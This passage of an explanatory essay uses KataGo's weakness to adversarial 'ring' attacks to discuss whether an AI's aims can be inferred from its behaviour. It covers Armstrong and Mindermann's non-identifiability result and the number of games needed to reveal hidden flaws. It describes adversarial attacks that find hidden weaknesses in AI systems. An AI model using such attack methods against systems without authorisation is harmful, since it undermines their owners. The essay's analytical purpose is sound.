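| Value of the move to B, if a loss is worth 1 | 0.05 | 0.98 |

Both players choose to play elsewhere. If they also play alike in every other position, no number of games will distinguish them.

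Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They are interested in programs that try to learn what people want by watching them. They describe an agent by a reward function $R$, which says how good each action is in each situation, and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, biases and false beliefs. An observer sees only the policy $\pi$, the agent's action in every situation, and looks for a pair such that

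$$p(R) = \pi.$$

For any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner makes this equation true, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce $\pi$. So even an observer who could predict every action perfectly could not rule out any reward function.

Both players need a special exception for rings, player A in its forecasts and player B in its aim. A preference for the simplest explanation therefore doesn't clearly favor player A, even though the exception in player B's aim makes it seem contrived.

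Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity doesn't help in general either. They measure it by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Running the planner on the reward produces the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. Some useless pairs come close to this minimum. In one, the planner always produces the policy $\pi$ and the reward is zero everywhere. In another, the planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, and the reward function rewards exactly the actions the agent takes. A description that people would find reasonable also specifies which actions are mistakes, which probably makes it longer.

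An observer can also reverse any description. If $-p$ is the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R).$$

In Go, this turns a strong player who tries to win into one who tries to lose and is extremely bad at losing. The two players make the same moves, and the second description is only slightly longer. These results depend partly on the choice of programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann call some of them semi-formal.

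The choice of description matters to anyone who acts on it. A helper that assumed KataGo was player B would help it lose its rings. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier general result that, whatever a helper does without knowing the true reward, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

Besides studying KataGo's moves, observers can read its training code, which shows that the value head forecasts wins. A forecast of a 99 percent chance of winning just before the ring is lost fits player A, since player B would forecast a defeat.

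The experiments with extra search support the same conclusion. More search should help player A save its rings and help player B lose them more reliably. With more search, KataGo saved more of them. This test makes a modest assumption about the planner, that looking further ahead makes a player better at pursuing its aim, whatever that is. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers always need some assumption of this kind, which they can't get from behaviour alone. People seem to share many such assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is acting irrationally.

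### Knowing everything a Go program knows

Participants in a forum discussion considered what it would take to know everything the best Go program has learned about Go. One proposed test was to predict, without running the program, how it would respond to an unfamiliar strategy, such as an opponent copying its moves. Another was to write a new program that plays the same way without copying the network's parameters.

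Several participants doubted that anyone could pass. Part of the network's knowledge might be a weighted sum of 20,000 features of the board, with no shorter description. Chess endgame tables raise a similar problem. They list the correct result for every position with a few pieces, and there may be nothing to understand beyond the list. Some thought a system that correctly answers any question about what the program knows would be enough.

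Someone also suggested measuring knowledge by how well a person predicts the program's moves, but a person could use a second copy of the program to predict them without gaining any understanding. Wang and colleagues note, for example, that many enthusiasts and professionals used KataGo for years, and as far as they know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. Nobody knew to give their copy the right position with a ring, which would have exposed the error immediately.

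A system that answers questions would have the same limitation. A person who could predict how KataGo would respond to unfamiliar strategies would have done better, because they would have known about the ring attack before an adversary found it.

### How many games would show the difference

Without knowing what to look for, an observer can watch games and wait for something unexpected. Suppose two descriptions of a player, such as counting each liberty once and adding up a running sum, imply different play in a share $d$ of its games. The chance of seeing at least one difference in $n$ games is

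$$1-(1-d)^n.$$

For a 95 percent chance, the observer needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-d)} \approx \frac{3}{d}.$$

| The descriptions differ in | Games for a 50% chance | Games for a 95% chance | Games for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 game in 100 | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 game in 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 game in 10,000 | 6,932 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Wu guesses that large, weak rings occur in fewer than one natural game in 1,000, so an observer would need at least about 3,000 games, which isn't many for such a popular program. But the observer learns nothing from a weak ring unless the opponent attacks it. If opponents attacked only one weak ring in 20, the descriptions would differ in one game in 20,000, and the observer would need about 60,000 games.

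The observer also has to recognise the difference. Suppose someone considers the running sum possible but gives it only a 1 percent chance of being right, and gives the correct count the other 99 percent. Suppose also that KataGo would lose a certain simple ring 90 percent of the time if it used the running sum, but only 0.1 percent of the time if it counted correctly. After one such loss, the probability of the running sum rises to

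$$\frac{0.01\times 0.9}{0.01\times 0.9+0.99\times 0.001}\approx 0.90.$$

A single game would make this observer fairly confident, while someone who had never thought of the running sum would attribute the same loss to a rare mistake.

Before the attack, Go players had no reason to think of the running sum. It is wrong whenever it differs from the number of liberties, so people have no use for it and no reason to teach it. Wu arrived at it after the attack, from his knowledge of convolutional networks and of a common programming mistake. People who start from human concepts tend to ask how well KataGo has learned each one, which doesn't lead them to a quantity that nobody uses.

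They also could not list every alternative. Suppose 20 kinds of position never come up in the games they have watched, and a player could judge each kind as alive or dead. Then $2^{20}$ combinations of judgments are possible, so more than a million descriptions fit the games equally well.

An adversary doesn't need such a list, because its training rewards wins and so steers it towards positions where KataGo's forecast is wrong, whatever the cause. It beat the 2022 network almost every time, so a single game was very likely to show a weakness that might not appear in thousands of ordinary games. Wang and colleagues suggest that such attacks could become an important tool for finding hidden weaknesses in AI systems.

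The adversary only supplies games, though, and people still have to find the description that explains them. It also won't reveal a distinction that KataGo draws better than people do, because that wouldn't make KataGo lose. The adversary also needs a way to decide who has won that doesn't depend on KataGo's evaluation, and the rules of Go provide one. For a system whose aim is unknown, researchers would first have to decide what counts as a loss, and Armstrong and Mindermann show that they can't learn this from the system's behaviour alone.
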